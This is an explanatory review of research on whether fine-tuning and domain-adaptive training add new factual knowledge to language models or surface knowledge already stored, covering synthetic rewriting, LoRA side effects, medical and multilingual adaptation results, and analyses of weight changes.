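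Acc(t) = p + C [1 − Σₖ μ(k) (1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of links that the document states and C is the further share that someone could deduce from it. The deducible links fall into groups, where μ(k) is the share in group k and aₖ is the chance that one round writes out a given link in that group. Some links turn up early because they lie on many paths between entities, and others take much longer. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of t, and then levels off at p + C. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, and it implies that no amount of rewriting can teach the model something that does not follow from the documents.

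EntiGraph is weaker evidence than the biographies that training can add facts, because Llama 3 may have trained on some of the QuALITY documents. Yang and colleagues consider the documents obscure enough for the experiment because GPT-4 answered 51.3 per cent of the questions correctly without them and 86.1 per cent with them. That gap shows that GPT-4 could not recall much of the material, but both models may still have encoded it, so some of Llama 3's 16.7-point gain could come from exposing stored knowledge.

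### Seven prompts instead of a graph

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, obtained similar results without extracting entities. They used seven fixed prompts to have a model explain a text's key concepts, draw up a mind map, work out implications, write difficult questions with answers, write a case study, write a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. After training on 455 million tokens of this text about the QuALITY documents, Llama 3 8B scored 57.03 per cent, slightly above EntiGraph. They generated the text with gpt-oss-120b, which costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo.

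They had a more striking result with 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, another reading comprehension test. Qwen2.5 7B rewrote the passages itself, so no stronger model supplied any facts. The rewrites came to about 120 million tokens, some 4,000 times the original amount, and the model was then trained on them. Its closed-book accuracy on 974 questions rose from 31.31 to 91.27 per cent, almost matching the 91.38 per cent that the unadapted model scored with the passages in the prompt.

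Plain rephrasing reached 86.86 per cent on SQuAD, so it worked much better there than it had for Yang and colleagues. This is probably because SQuAD passages are short and each answer is a phrase from the passage, so the model has little to deduce and mainly needs to see the same statement in several forms. Those forms have to differ, though. SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that does the rewriting, was ahead with small amounts of text but reached only 74.23 per cent at 120 million tokens, because its outputs had become so similar that adding more barely helped.

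We can't tell from the SQuAD result how many of the facts were new to Qwen, because its developers very probably included Wikipedia in its training data. If Qwen, like the small Gemma models, had encoded many Wikipedia facts that it could not recall, a good part of its 60-point gain came from making those facts recallable.

### Documents from after pretraining

Testing a model on news from after its pretraining data ends avoids most of this problem. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022. They trained it on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, then asked it 468 questions about the events. Training on the articles alone improved its answers modestly, while training on varied rewrites of the articles improved them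 much more. Rewrites by GPT-4o could have included outside knowledge of the events, but rewrites by Llama 2 itself were also effective.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* went further and checked that its documents were missing from the pretraining data. The researchers collected 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US appeals courts and 12 medical case reports, all published after OLMo 2's cutoff. For each document, they searched OLMo 2's public training data for the title and ten randomly chosen sentences, and found no matches.

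They compared paraphrases of a document with what they call auxiliary views, which explain the same document in the form of a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. In one experiment they resumed pretraining the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model for 100 steps, mixing the new text into its usual data. They devoted the same number of tokens to the documents in every training mixture. Factual questions ask for something the document states, and inference questions require the model to combine facts from it.

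| Text about the new documents | Factual: log-probability of the answer | Factual: multiple choice | Inference: log-probability of the answer | Inference: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
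| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Training on the original documents alone raised the log-probability of the factual answers by 6.3. If these are natural logarithms, a typical answer became more than 500 times as probable. OLMo 2 could not have encoded these facts before, so exposing stored knowledge does not explain the change, although domain fit might explain some of it. At a log-probability of −9.56, a typical answer still has a probability of only about 1 in 14,000. The model had gained information about the documents but would still fail to state most of the facts.

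Adding auxiliary views to the mixture improved factual answers, even though these views contain the exact answer phrases less often than the original documents do. The researchers conclude that a broader understanding of a subject makes it easier to memorise particular facts about it. They tried eleven versions of the model that wrote the views, and the version that knew least about the three fields produced the most useful text. This suggests that OLMo 2 learned from the documents rather than from the writing model's own knowledge, which supports the view that training adds new knowledge.

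Paraphrasing made almost no difference in this experiment, which seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li. The researchers attribute the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. With small batches, OLMo 2's performance on inference questions improved for about 20 exposures to the original documents, then got sharply worse as the model overfitted. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. Large batches mix the new documents with more general text, which also prevents overfitting, so paraphrasing helps less.

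In a separate experiment on the papers and court opinions, the researchers added textbook chapters covering the background needed to understand each document, but none of the document's own findings. They report that these prerequisites helped more with inference, while the works that the documents cite helped more with factual recall, but the differences are very small. Prerequisites raised the log-probability of inference answers by 3.97 and of factual answers by 6.68, compared with 3.88 and 6.87 for cited works. An equal amount of extra paraphrasing gave gains of 3.95 on inference and 7.35 on facts, so prerequisites were no better than paraphrases for inference and somewhat worse for facts. Prerequisites look more useful when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, which they raised by 5 to 7 points on inference questions and 2 to 3 on factual ones.

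### Is learning a style different from learning a fact?

Zhao and colleagues began with two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to confirm the common belief that fine-tuning changes a model's style more easily than it adds facts. In the first, they trained copies of the model on conversations in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched 96.3 per cent of the copies' replies to the right tone. In the second, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, a period its original training data didn't cover, and it correctly answered 11 per cent of questions about them.

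They argue that the two tasks nevertheless do not differ in kind. Teaching a model to write in British English is much like teaching it to write as if it were British. A small further change would have it write as an athlete who plays for England, and another would have it write as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. This last step amounts to teaching the model a fact about the world, though a false one. On this view, facts seem harder to teach because the usual experiments on facts also involve more information, more numbers, and training text that looks nothing like the test.

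To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of Gemini 1.5 on facts about real things, fictional things and characters for the model to play. They gave each fact about the same amount of training text. Format mattered a great deal, with question-and-answer pairs working best on almost every test and encyclopedia-style articles among the worst. Models trained on these pairs were even better at filling gaps in articles than models trained on articles. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. Facts about a character for the model to play were not clearly easier to learn than facts about the world.

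This is good evidence that fine-tuning can add facts, because the fictional ones were new to Gemini by design. It is less convincing evidence that learning a style is the same kind of task as learning facts. Gemini could already write sarcastically, and training only had to make it do so every time. Zhao and colleagues estimate that learning a tone takes about 5 bits, enough to choose one of 32 styles the model already has. Gemini did not already have the heat index in a Philippine town on a day in April 2024, so training could not simply select it. The comparison between characters and real things does not test this difference, since the facts about the characters were also new.

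These experiments used LoRA on datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect different trends when training is large enough to count as continued pretraining.

### Product manuals at Hitachi

In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on documents about JP1, Hitachi's software for managing IT systems, which has its own terms and rules. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 193 JP1 documents (18.3 million tokens) mixed with general Japanese text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 12,305 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from the JP1 manuals.

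They measured memorisation by the model's perplexity on passages from the manuals, and recall by its answers to 42 closed-book questions about the same passages. Both improved with more passes through the documents, though recall peaked after the third. Less supervised fine-tuning gave better memorisation but slightly worse recall, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it.

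The main test used ten real customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. The adapted model answered them successfully 39 per cent of the time. To find out where it failed, Tsunokake and colleagues ran what they call oracle tests, which supplied parts of the solution in the prompt. One version included the relevant passages from the manuals, and another included the conclusions an expert would draw from them. With the passages, the original Qwen model did about as well as the adapted model did without them. With the conclusions, the adapted model improved considerably but still made mistakes, while GPT-4o succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The adapted model could recall much of what it needed but often failed to reason with it.

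Tsunokake and colleagues conclude that adaptation solved the problem of "eliciting" relevant facts. Here the word mostly refers to recalling text on which the model had just trained, which would more naturally count as adding knowledge than as surfacing it, unless Qwen already knew the facts. Hitachi publishes JP1 manuals on its website, so Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of them, and the team reports no check for this. Improved recall could therefore come from new facts, better access to old ones, or both.

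The match between the two models is also weaker evidence than it seems. The supervised stage used thousands of examples in the style of a support desk, so the adapted model may have become better at writing such answers as well as at remembering the manuals. The test had only ten customer questions, so one or two could account for much of the score. In a separate review of 20 questions, JP1 experts found the adapted model's answers useful in 10 cases, compared with 7 for the original model both with and without retrieval. They considered none of the answers good enough to send to a customer unchanged.

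### Forgetting and overconfidence

Adding facts can damage what a model already knows, as Gekhman and colleagues found with PaLM 2 in 2024. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues measured the damage in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025). They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and asked the model each one with ten different prompts. The model always answered 2,732 of them correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They then trained LoRA adapters on 1 to 3,000 of the facts the model had never got right.

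The adapters were as small as possible for the layers they modified, with about 1.8 million weights, or 0.02 per cent of the model. Even so, after ten passes the model had learned essentially all of the facts in sets of up to 500, and 98 per cent of a set of 3,000. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that an adapter acts through a frozen network, which limits what a given change to the adapter's weights can do, but that limit evidently leaves room for a few thousand short answers.

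Training on even one new fact had side effects. The original model declined to answer about 15 per cent of the questions, usually saying that it could not find or verify the information. After training on one new fact it declined about 4 per cent, and after training on ten it declined none. It had not learned the answers to those questions, so it was now guessing. Training on ten facts also made the model fail completely on 409 of the 2,732 questions that it had always answered correctly. Some of these models gave the same answers repeatedly, and "Alençon", the name of a French town, appeared 9,393 times. After training on 500 new facts, with one known fact added for each, the model failed completely on 802 of the 2,732 questions. Scores on general tests of knowledge and truthfulness also fell.

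Mixing some familiar facts into the retraining data generally gave a better balance between facts gained and lost, but did not prevent the losses. The training settings were fairly aggressive, so gentler ones might do less harm. Abonizio and colleagues found that retrieval has side effects too, often lowering scores on unrelated tests more than training did.

Pletenev and colleagues also found apparent gains on facts outside the training set, which look like stored knowledge that training exposed. After training on ten facts, the model consistently gave correct answers to 111 questions that it had never answered correctly before, and at least 101 of these questions were not in the training data. But the original model had declined to answer in 21 per cent of the 111 cases, and in 27 per cent the correct answer was one that the new model gave far too often. So some of these gains are probably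 lucky guesses.

Some of the study's "unknown" facts may not have been new to the model either. The questions were new, but the facts came from Wikipedia, so the model could have encoded some of them without producing them in its answers.

### How much of an ordinary domain gain is new knowledge?

Fine-tuning can add facts that a model lacked. Gemini learned facts about things that do not exist, and OLMo 2 gained information from documents that its developers could not have included in its pretraining data. These results do not show that a typical medical or legal model owes most of its improvement to new facts. The large gains in recall came from training on question-and-answer pairs or on text that a model had rewritten hundreds or thousands of times. Developers who train only on their original documents can expect smaller gains, judging by Gemini's 11 per cent on Wikipedia articles and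 the drop in accuracy when Llama 3 trained on the original QuALITY texts.

Those were very small collections, however. Yang and colleagues list earlier adaptation projects in medicine, law, mathematics and programming that used between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. A corpus of that size already contains varied wording, because thousands of papers describe the side effects of a common drug in different ways. But those side effects probably also appeared many times in the base model's general training data. The model is most likely to lack rare facts, and a rare fact may appear only once in a medical corpus. The invented biographies were hard to recall under the same condition.

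A hospital's own treatment rules may appear in thousands of its private notes, in many doctors' words, but nowhere on the public internet. New knowledge should therefore account for more of the improvement in a model trained on those notes than in one trained on published papers. To measure the difference, researchers would have to establish which of the tested facts the base model had encoded before adaptation, and none of these studies of real domain text did this for individual facts.

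## How much do domain-adapted models gain over their base models now?

Adapting RoBERTa to scientific text in 2020 raised its scores on most tasks, but its original training data included few scientific papers. Later general models trained on far more text, often including the medical papers that developers use for adaptation. Even so, by 2024 developers typically followed each stronger general model with a version adapted to medicine.

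### Medical models against their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their general-purpose base models. With three worked examples in the prompt (the 3-shot setting), the medical model was significantly better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and worse in 38.2 per cent. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to ten models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and added questions about clinical notes.

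A model's score can depend on trivial features of the prompt, so they chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, or 110 combinations, and kept the one that scored best on validation questions. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95 per cent of those differences were all above or all below zero.

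Each comparison in the table pairs one medical model with one dataset.

| Questions | Setting | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After supervised fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
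| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After supervised fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

When Jeong and colleagues dropped these precautions, choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model and counting any difference in accuracy as a win, the share of wins in the top row rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent. Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its 3-shot comparisons on medical knowledge when each model had its own prompt, but 54.5 per cent when its base model had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt. On one test, the two models' best prompt layouts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash signs marked the word "Question". According to Jeong and colleagues, none of the developers of these medical models had tested whether their reported gains were statistically significant.

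The 3-shot result on clinical notes is the least favorable to adaptation, but also the least reliable. It comes from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets) because the notes in the other five datasets were too long to fit alongside worked examples. Two of the three datasets test whether a model knows what an abbreviation in a note means, and the third tests whether it can tell if one statement follows from another. Where developers disclosed their medical training text, it was mostly published papers, guidelines and exam questions, which differ greatly from hospital notes, so a model adapted to notes might do better.

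Some of the ten models had other training besides adaptive fine-tuning. The three Med42 models were trained largely on questions with answers, and Clinical-Camel's training text included chatbot conversations. OpenBioLLM's developers did not disclose its training text. Only four models (Meditron in two sizes, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM) were trained on papers and guidelines alone, and they did no better than the rest. In the 3-shot tests of medical knowledge, they beat their base models in 6 of 52 comparisons, all with BioMistral, tied in 20 and lost in 26.

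Many of the losses came from badly formed answers. BioMedGPT-LM, for example, often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues allowed the models to answer only with an option letter, losses in the 3-shot knowledge tests fell from 38.2 to 14.6 per cent. Wins barely changed, at 11.2 per cent, so most of the losses became ties.

### Did the base models already know the material?

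Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have strong medical knowledge. Training data for general models often includes PubMed papers, so adaptation may have repeated text the base model had already seen. If so, the text contained few new facts to add. Repeating it was still a good opportunity to expose facts the model had already stored, but the scores show little sign of that either.

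The ties do not prove that the base models knew the material, because scores would also stay level if the base models lacked many of the facts and further training on the papers failed to make them usable. Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorised biographies almost perfectly and still could not answer questions about them. Multiple-choice questions may also have hidden some cases where training exposed stored knowledge, because a model can recognise an answer it cannot recall. If the base model can already pick hearing loss from a list of four possible side effects of tarvolin, its score stays the same when training teaches it to name hearing loss unprompted.

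Results after supervised fine-tuning suggest that adaptation did leave something useful in the weights. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to train both models in each pair on a dataset's own questions and answers, which should have removed most differences in how well they followed the format. On medical knowledge, the medical models won just over half of the comparisons and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 percentage points and could reflect either new facts or familiarity with medical language. On clinical notes, nearly every comparison was a tie, but all the models did well on those tasks after fine-tuning, which left little room for a difference.

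### Style and facts in German medicine

Doll and colleagues found clearer gains in their German study and used checkpoints to track when the gains appeared. They started from the chat versions of the eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and trained each one once on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. At each of the 18 checkpoints, they merged the adapted weights with the original ones, a form of averaging that helps a model keep its ability to follow instructions. They used GPT-5-mini to judge the merged model's replies to 216 medical prompts against the original model's. They also gave the merged models four multiple-choice tests in German.

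To compare how quickly the two kinds of score improved, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score settles, and τ sets how quickly the score approaches A. The curve covers 90 per cent of the distance from y₀ to A when x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The medians of 1.7 billion tokens for preference and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy come from these curves. Preference settled before accuracy in five of the six models where both curves fitted well (p = 0.06).

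A judge model's preference may reflect only style, so Doll and colleagues added a check that does not use a judge. They compared the token frequencies in each model's replies with those in the original model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 bit for replies that share no tokens. In the five models with a clear trend, the shift reached 90 per cent of its total after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. Token frequencies therefore settled at about the same point in training as the judge's preference.

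Results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians wrote scoring criteria for, also suggest that the early gains were mostly domain fit. Doll and colleagues used 180 of the conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. Only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B, ended above their starting scores, with Qwen2.5 7B rising from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of 1. These two also had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy. For five of the other six, the judge preferred the adapted model's replies to the original model's, but the adapted model's replies scored about the same or worse on the physicians' criteria.

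Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model learned identifiers it had already partly learned much faster than entirely new ones, so the slow pace of the later, factual gains slightly favours the view that training added new knowledge rather than exposed stored knowledge. But exposing stored knowledge would also be slow over billions of tokens of mixed web pages if training exposes a fact only when the text touches on something related.

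An earlier experiment by the same group shows more clearly how much the medical content contributed. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the German medical pages and another on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, in which fewer than one document in a hundred was medical. The average score on four medical tests rose from 59.1 per cent before training to 61.7 per cent with the random text and 64.9 per cent with the medical text.

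Nearly half of the gain, then, did not require a medical corpus. The random text is unlikely to have taught Qwen many medical facts, but it may have helped the model use knowledge in German that it had learned mainly from other languages. We could call that surfacing, or domain fit with German as the domain, and we can't tell from the experiment which description fits better. The differences are also uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On one of the four tests, a translated medical exam, training on the random text gave a slightly higher score than training on the medical text (53.2 against 52.6 per cent).

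### Do larger models gain less?

The same experiment included a model with 24 billion weights. The table gives average scores on the four German tests.

| Model | Before adaptation | After adaptation | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Adaptation raised the largest model's score by only 1.6 points, about the size of the standard error. But that model started at 72 per cent, so it had fewer errors to correct. After merging, the three models made 13, 15 and 11 per cent fewer errors than they originally had, so the largest model's disadvantage is smaller than it appears from the raw gains.

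For open-ended answers, a judge preferred the merged Qwen model to the original in 66 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the original 24-billion-weight model to its merged version. Doll and colleagues suspect that this merged version did worse because of the merging method or the training settings, which they had not tuned for a model of that size. Hitachi's adapted 72-billion-weight model, which also had supervised fine-tuning, showed only a modest gain in the review by JP1 experts.

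Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, also expected specialisation to help larger models less, but found that it did not. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and a 58-billion-token collection of Portuguese web pages from 2022. They filtered three sets of 8.4 billion tokens each from the collection, on law, medicine and accounting. For each model, they trained one copy on the whole collection once and three others on one filtered set each, seven times over, so that all four copies used the same amount of computation. They tested the models on Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, which are newer than the web pages.

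The specialised models did better than the general copies in all three domains and at every size. The 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens, using 4.3 times less computation than the general copy needed. For the smallest model, the factor was only 1.6. The general copies did better on exams in other subjects, so the filter had done more than pick out better-written pages.

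The general copy also trained on the legal pages, because they were part of the whole collection. The largest legal model had gone through those pages one and a half times when it reached its best result, and the general copy had gone through most of them once when it reached its own. The specialised model's advantage therefore came mainly from seeing the legal text with less unrelated text in between, not from facts that the general copy never saw. Either copy could have learned new facts about Brazilian law from those pages.

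There is also a problem with how they scored the exams. For each question they took the probability P that the model gave to the letter of the correct answer and calculated a perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P) = 1/P

Malaquias Junior and colleagues then averaged this perplexity over all questions. A few confident mistakes can dominate such an average. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.02 on another. Its average perplexity is about 25.6, even though it answers one of the two correctly. A model that guesses blindly among four letters gives each a probability of 0.25 and has an average of 4. The specialised models could therefore have improved partly by making fewer confident mistakes, without answering more questions correctly. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its result on the exam, which makes the scores higher than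 they would be on a new exam.

### Why the findings differ

Overlap between the base model's training data and the new text probably explains part of the disagreement. English medical papers are common in pretraining data, while pages about Brazilian law are much rarer. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) is an extreme case because only 0.05 per cent of the pretraining corpus for its base model, Llama 2, was Portuguese. According to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), training Llama 2 on 10 billion tokens of educational and scientific Portuguese could produce better results than training it on 100 billion unfiltered tokens from the same collection. If the gain had come only from more exposure to Portuguese, the larger corpus should have worked at least as well. The filtered text may have contained more useful facts or looked more like the tests.

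Training on unfamiliar text does not guarantee a gain, however. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that continued pretraining in Portuguese has improved some models greatly, while others have improved only modestly or become worse at certain tasks.

Language also matters because a base model may know a fact in English but fail a question about it in German. The random-text experiment suggests that closing this gap accounts for a good part of the German improvement. Jeong and colleagues tested English models on English questions, so there was no such gap to close.

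Prompting could have inflated the positive results. The German and Portuguese experiments do not report a search for each model's best prompt, the step that removed most of the apparent gains in English. Some of the original Qwen models' errors might disappear with a different prompt layout. The gap between the copies trained on medical and random German text is less exposed to this problem because both went through the same kind of training, but they can still respond differently to the same prompt.

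Merging may explain why the German models avoided the heavy losses in the English study. Adaptation lowered Qwen3 4B's score on mathematical word problems from 71.2 to 57.9 per cent, while raising its score on a broad multiple-choice test from 64.1 to 65.9. After merging, the mathematics score was 72.2. Training on web pages had evidently damaged the model's ability to work through a problem and write out the answer, and restoring some of the original weights repaired it. The medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested may have had similar damage, since many of their losses disappeared when the test only required choosing a letter.

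Multiple-choice scores can fail to show better recall, but they can also rise because a model gets better at ruling out wrong options. None of these experiments compared short free-text answers about individual facts before and after adaptation, although a doctor asking about tarvolin would need that kind of answer.

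## What changes inside the model?

The test scores of domain-adapted models fit more than one explanation, so it makes sense to look at the weights. If adaptation mostly surfaces stored knowledge, we might expect it to leave a model's existing mechanisms in place and change only how the model uses them. Researchers have mostly found that fine-tuning changes models less than one might think, but a model may still have learned something new.

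### Wrappers around existing abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used tasks so simple that they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning. In one set-up, they used a software library called Tracr to translate a written procedure directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In another, they trained a small transformer on artificial strings of letters. Among other tasks, it learned to count how often a, b or c appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's.

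In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's could get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. Models that had little pretraining on counting b's used this shortcut. They did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it.

These models no longer gave the right answer when asked to count a's, but they still counted them internally, since a linear probe could read the number from the hidden states. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small part that fine-tuning added, because it transforms the output of an existing ability but leaves the ability intact.

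Further training also restored the lost ability. If pretraining had included plenty of training on b's, the model relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included little, the model needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After fine-tuning, two of the six versions wrote twists in 12 per cent of stories, the same share as a control model pretrained on data without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, these two wrote twists in 44 and 56 per cent of stories, and the control in 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the two versions reached 81 and 69 per cent and the control 44 per cent, so the fine-tuned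 models had evidently kept something from pretraining that the control lacked.

This is good evidence that a model can lose a behaviour without losing the ability behind it. If the hospital's adapted model stops listing nausea as a side effect of tarvolin, the fact may still be in its weights. But the experiments concern procedures rather than facts. Counting a's and adding one works for every string in the training data, while no simple transformation of what a model knows about other drugs will produce tarvolin's side effects. Jain and colleagues also deliberately built the shortcut into the data, and assumed that a pretrained model will rarely lack an ability relevant to its new task. That assumption is reasonable for broad skills but false for a hospital's private treatment rules.

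The learning rate also mattered. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate used in pretraining. At the higher rate, some models lost part of the original ability, and the probe read the count of a's less accurately.

### What continued pretraining does to the weights

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied adaptive fine-tuning directly by continuing to pretrain OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 10 to 50 billion tokens of mathematics, instructions, computer code or general text. They also examined the OLMo team's own 32-billion-weight model before and after a similar stage of training.

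Their main tool was singular value decomposition. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The decomposition breaks a matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u. These patterns are called singular vectors, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection between them.

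Continued pretraining barely changed the singular values. Borodin and colleagues confirmed this by restoring the original singular values in a model adapted to mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, stayed the same. Nearly all the adaptation was in the singular vectors, which had rotated.

It is tempting to read this as support for surfacing, since the model seems to have kept its old components and merely reconnected them. But the connections may be where the facts are. Imagine a tiny matrix that links tarvolin to hearing loss and a second drug to nausea, both with strength 1:

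| | Tarvolin | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss | 1 | 0 |
| Nausea | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the two rows of numbers links tarvolin to nausea and the second drug to hearing loss. Both facts have changed, but the singular values are still 1 and 1. Singular values can therefore remain stable however much new factual content the model gains.

Borodin and colleagues also tested how much of the change from maths training a model needs. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The researchers reset attention heads to their state before adaptation, starting with those that had changed little during maths training compared with training on general text. They could reset up to 60 per cent of the heads without a measurable loss of quality. Resetting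 about 15 per cent of the heads in the 7-billion-weight model improved its GSM8K result by up to 4 per cent. The 32-billion-weight model performed better with every head reset than with none reset.

Much of what training does to attention heads thus seems unnecessary or slightly harmful, at least in large, well-trained models. In a small model with only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, resetting heads quickly ruined performance. However, all these tests kept the changes to the MLP blocks, and there is evidence that these blocks are important for recalling facts, so resetting the heads may have left most of the new knowledge in place.

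A second test, by Borodin and colleagues, did include the MLP blocks. They applied the decomposition to the change in each matrix and dropped its weakest parts. They could drop half of the parts in the 7-billion-weight model and 70 per cent in the 13-billion-weight one before GSM8K accuracy fell, but the smallest model lost about a tenth of its accuracy when they dropped 30 per cent. The 7-billion-weight model works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so dropping half still leaves about 2,000 parts in the change to each MLP matrix, which is plenty of room for new facts.

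The benchmarks test mathematics, reading comprehension, code and common sense, but not closed-book recall of facts from the new text. They therefore provide limited evidence about knowledge and could miss the loss of those facts.

One result suggests that test scores can miss useful differences between models. Borodin and colleagues compared models with 1 billion weights that had received between 20 billion and 4 trillion tokens of general pretraining. All were similarly poor at mathematics at first, but after further training on the same 20 billion tokens, the models with more pretraining were better at it. They may already have had some mathematical ability that they could not yet use, or they may just have had a better grasp of language and so learned more from the new text.

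### Improvement from random noise

A more direct way to test for stored ability is to change the weights without teaching the model anything. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, many times over, and tested each altered copy. They define the density of solutions around a model with weights θ as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where ε is the noise, s is the score on a task and m is the margin of improvement. The density is the chance that a random change raises the score by at least m.

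Almost any random change to a small model's weights harms its performance, but many random changes to a large model's weights preserve or improve it. None of the altered copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights did as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, whereas 64 per cent of the copies of the 32-billion-weight model matched or beat their original. A change that helped a lot with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts, meaning altered copies that are each good at particular tasks.

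One method based on this makes up to 5,000 altered copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on every test question. It mostly matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation.

Random noise contains no information about mathematics. The 200 examples contain some, but the method uses them only to choose among copies of the model, which can teach very little of a skill. Most of the improvement must therefore draw on what the model could already do. Some of the improvement was only in format. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight model gained 19.0 per cent of the test questions by fixing the format of answers that the original had already worked out, and a further 12.3 per cent by solving questions that the original had got wrong.

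The thicket may not be needed to explain these gains. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) kept the selection and voting but added random numbers to the model's output scores instead of its weights, so that each "copy" had a fixed preference for some tokens over others. On a set of competition maths problems, OLMo 3 7B solved 63.3 per cent without help, 74.7 per cent with 1,000 noisy copies of its weights and 81.3 per cent with 1,000 noisy versions of its output. Sampling many answers from the original model and taking the most common one gave 77.7 per cent.

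That weakens the claim that experts lie close to the pretrained weights, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule it out, and their language experiments only cover models with up to 7 billion weights. The same result strengthens the case for stored ability, because when the weights never change, the correct solutions can only come from abilities the model already had.

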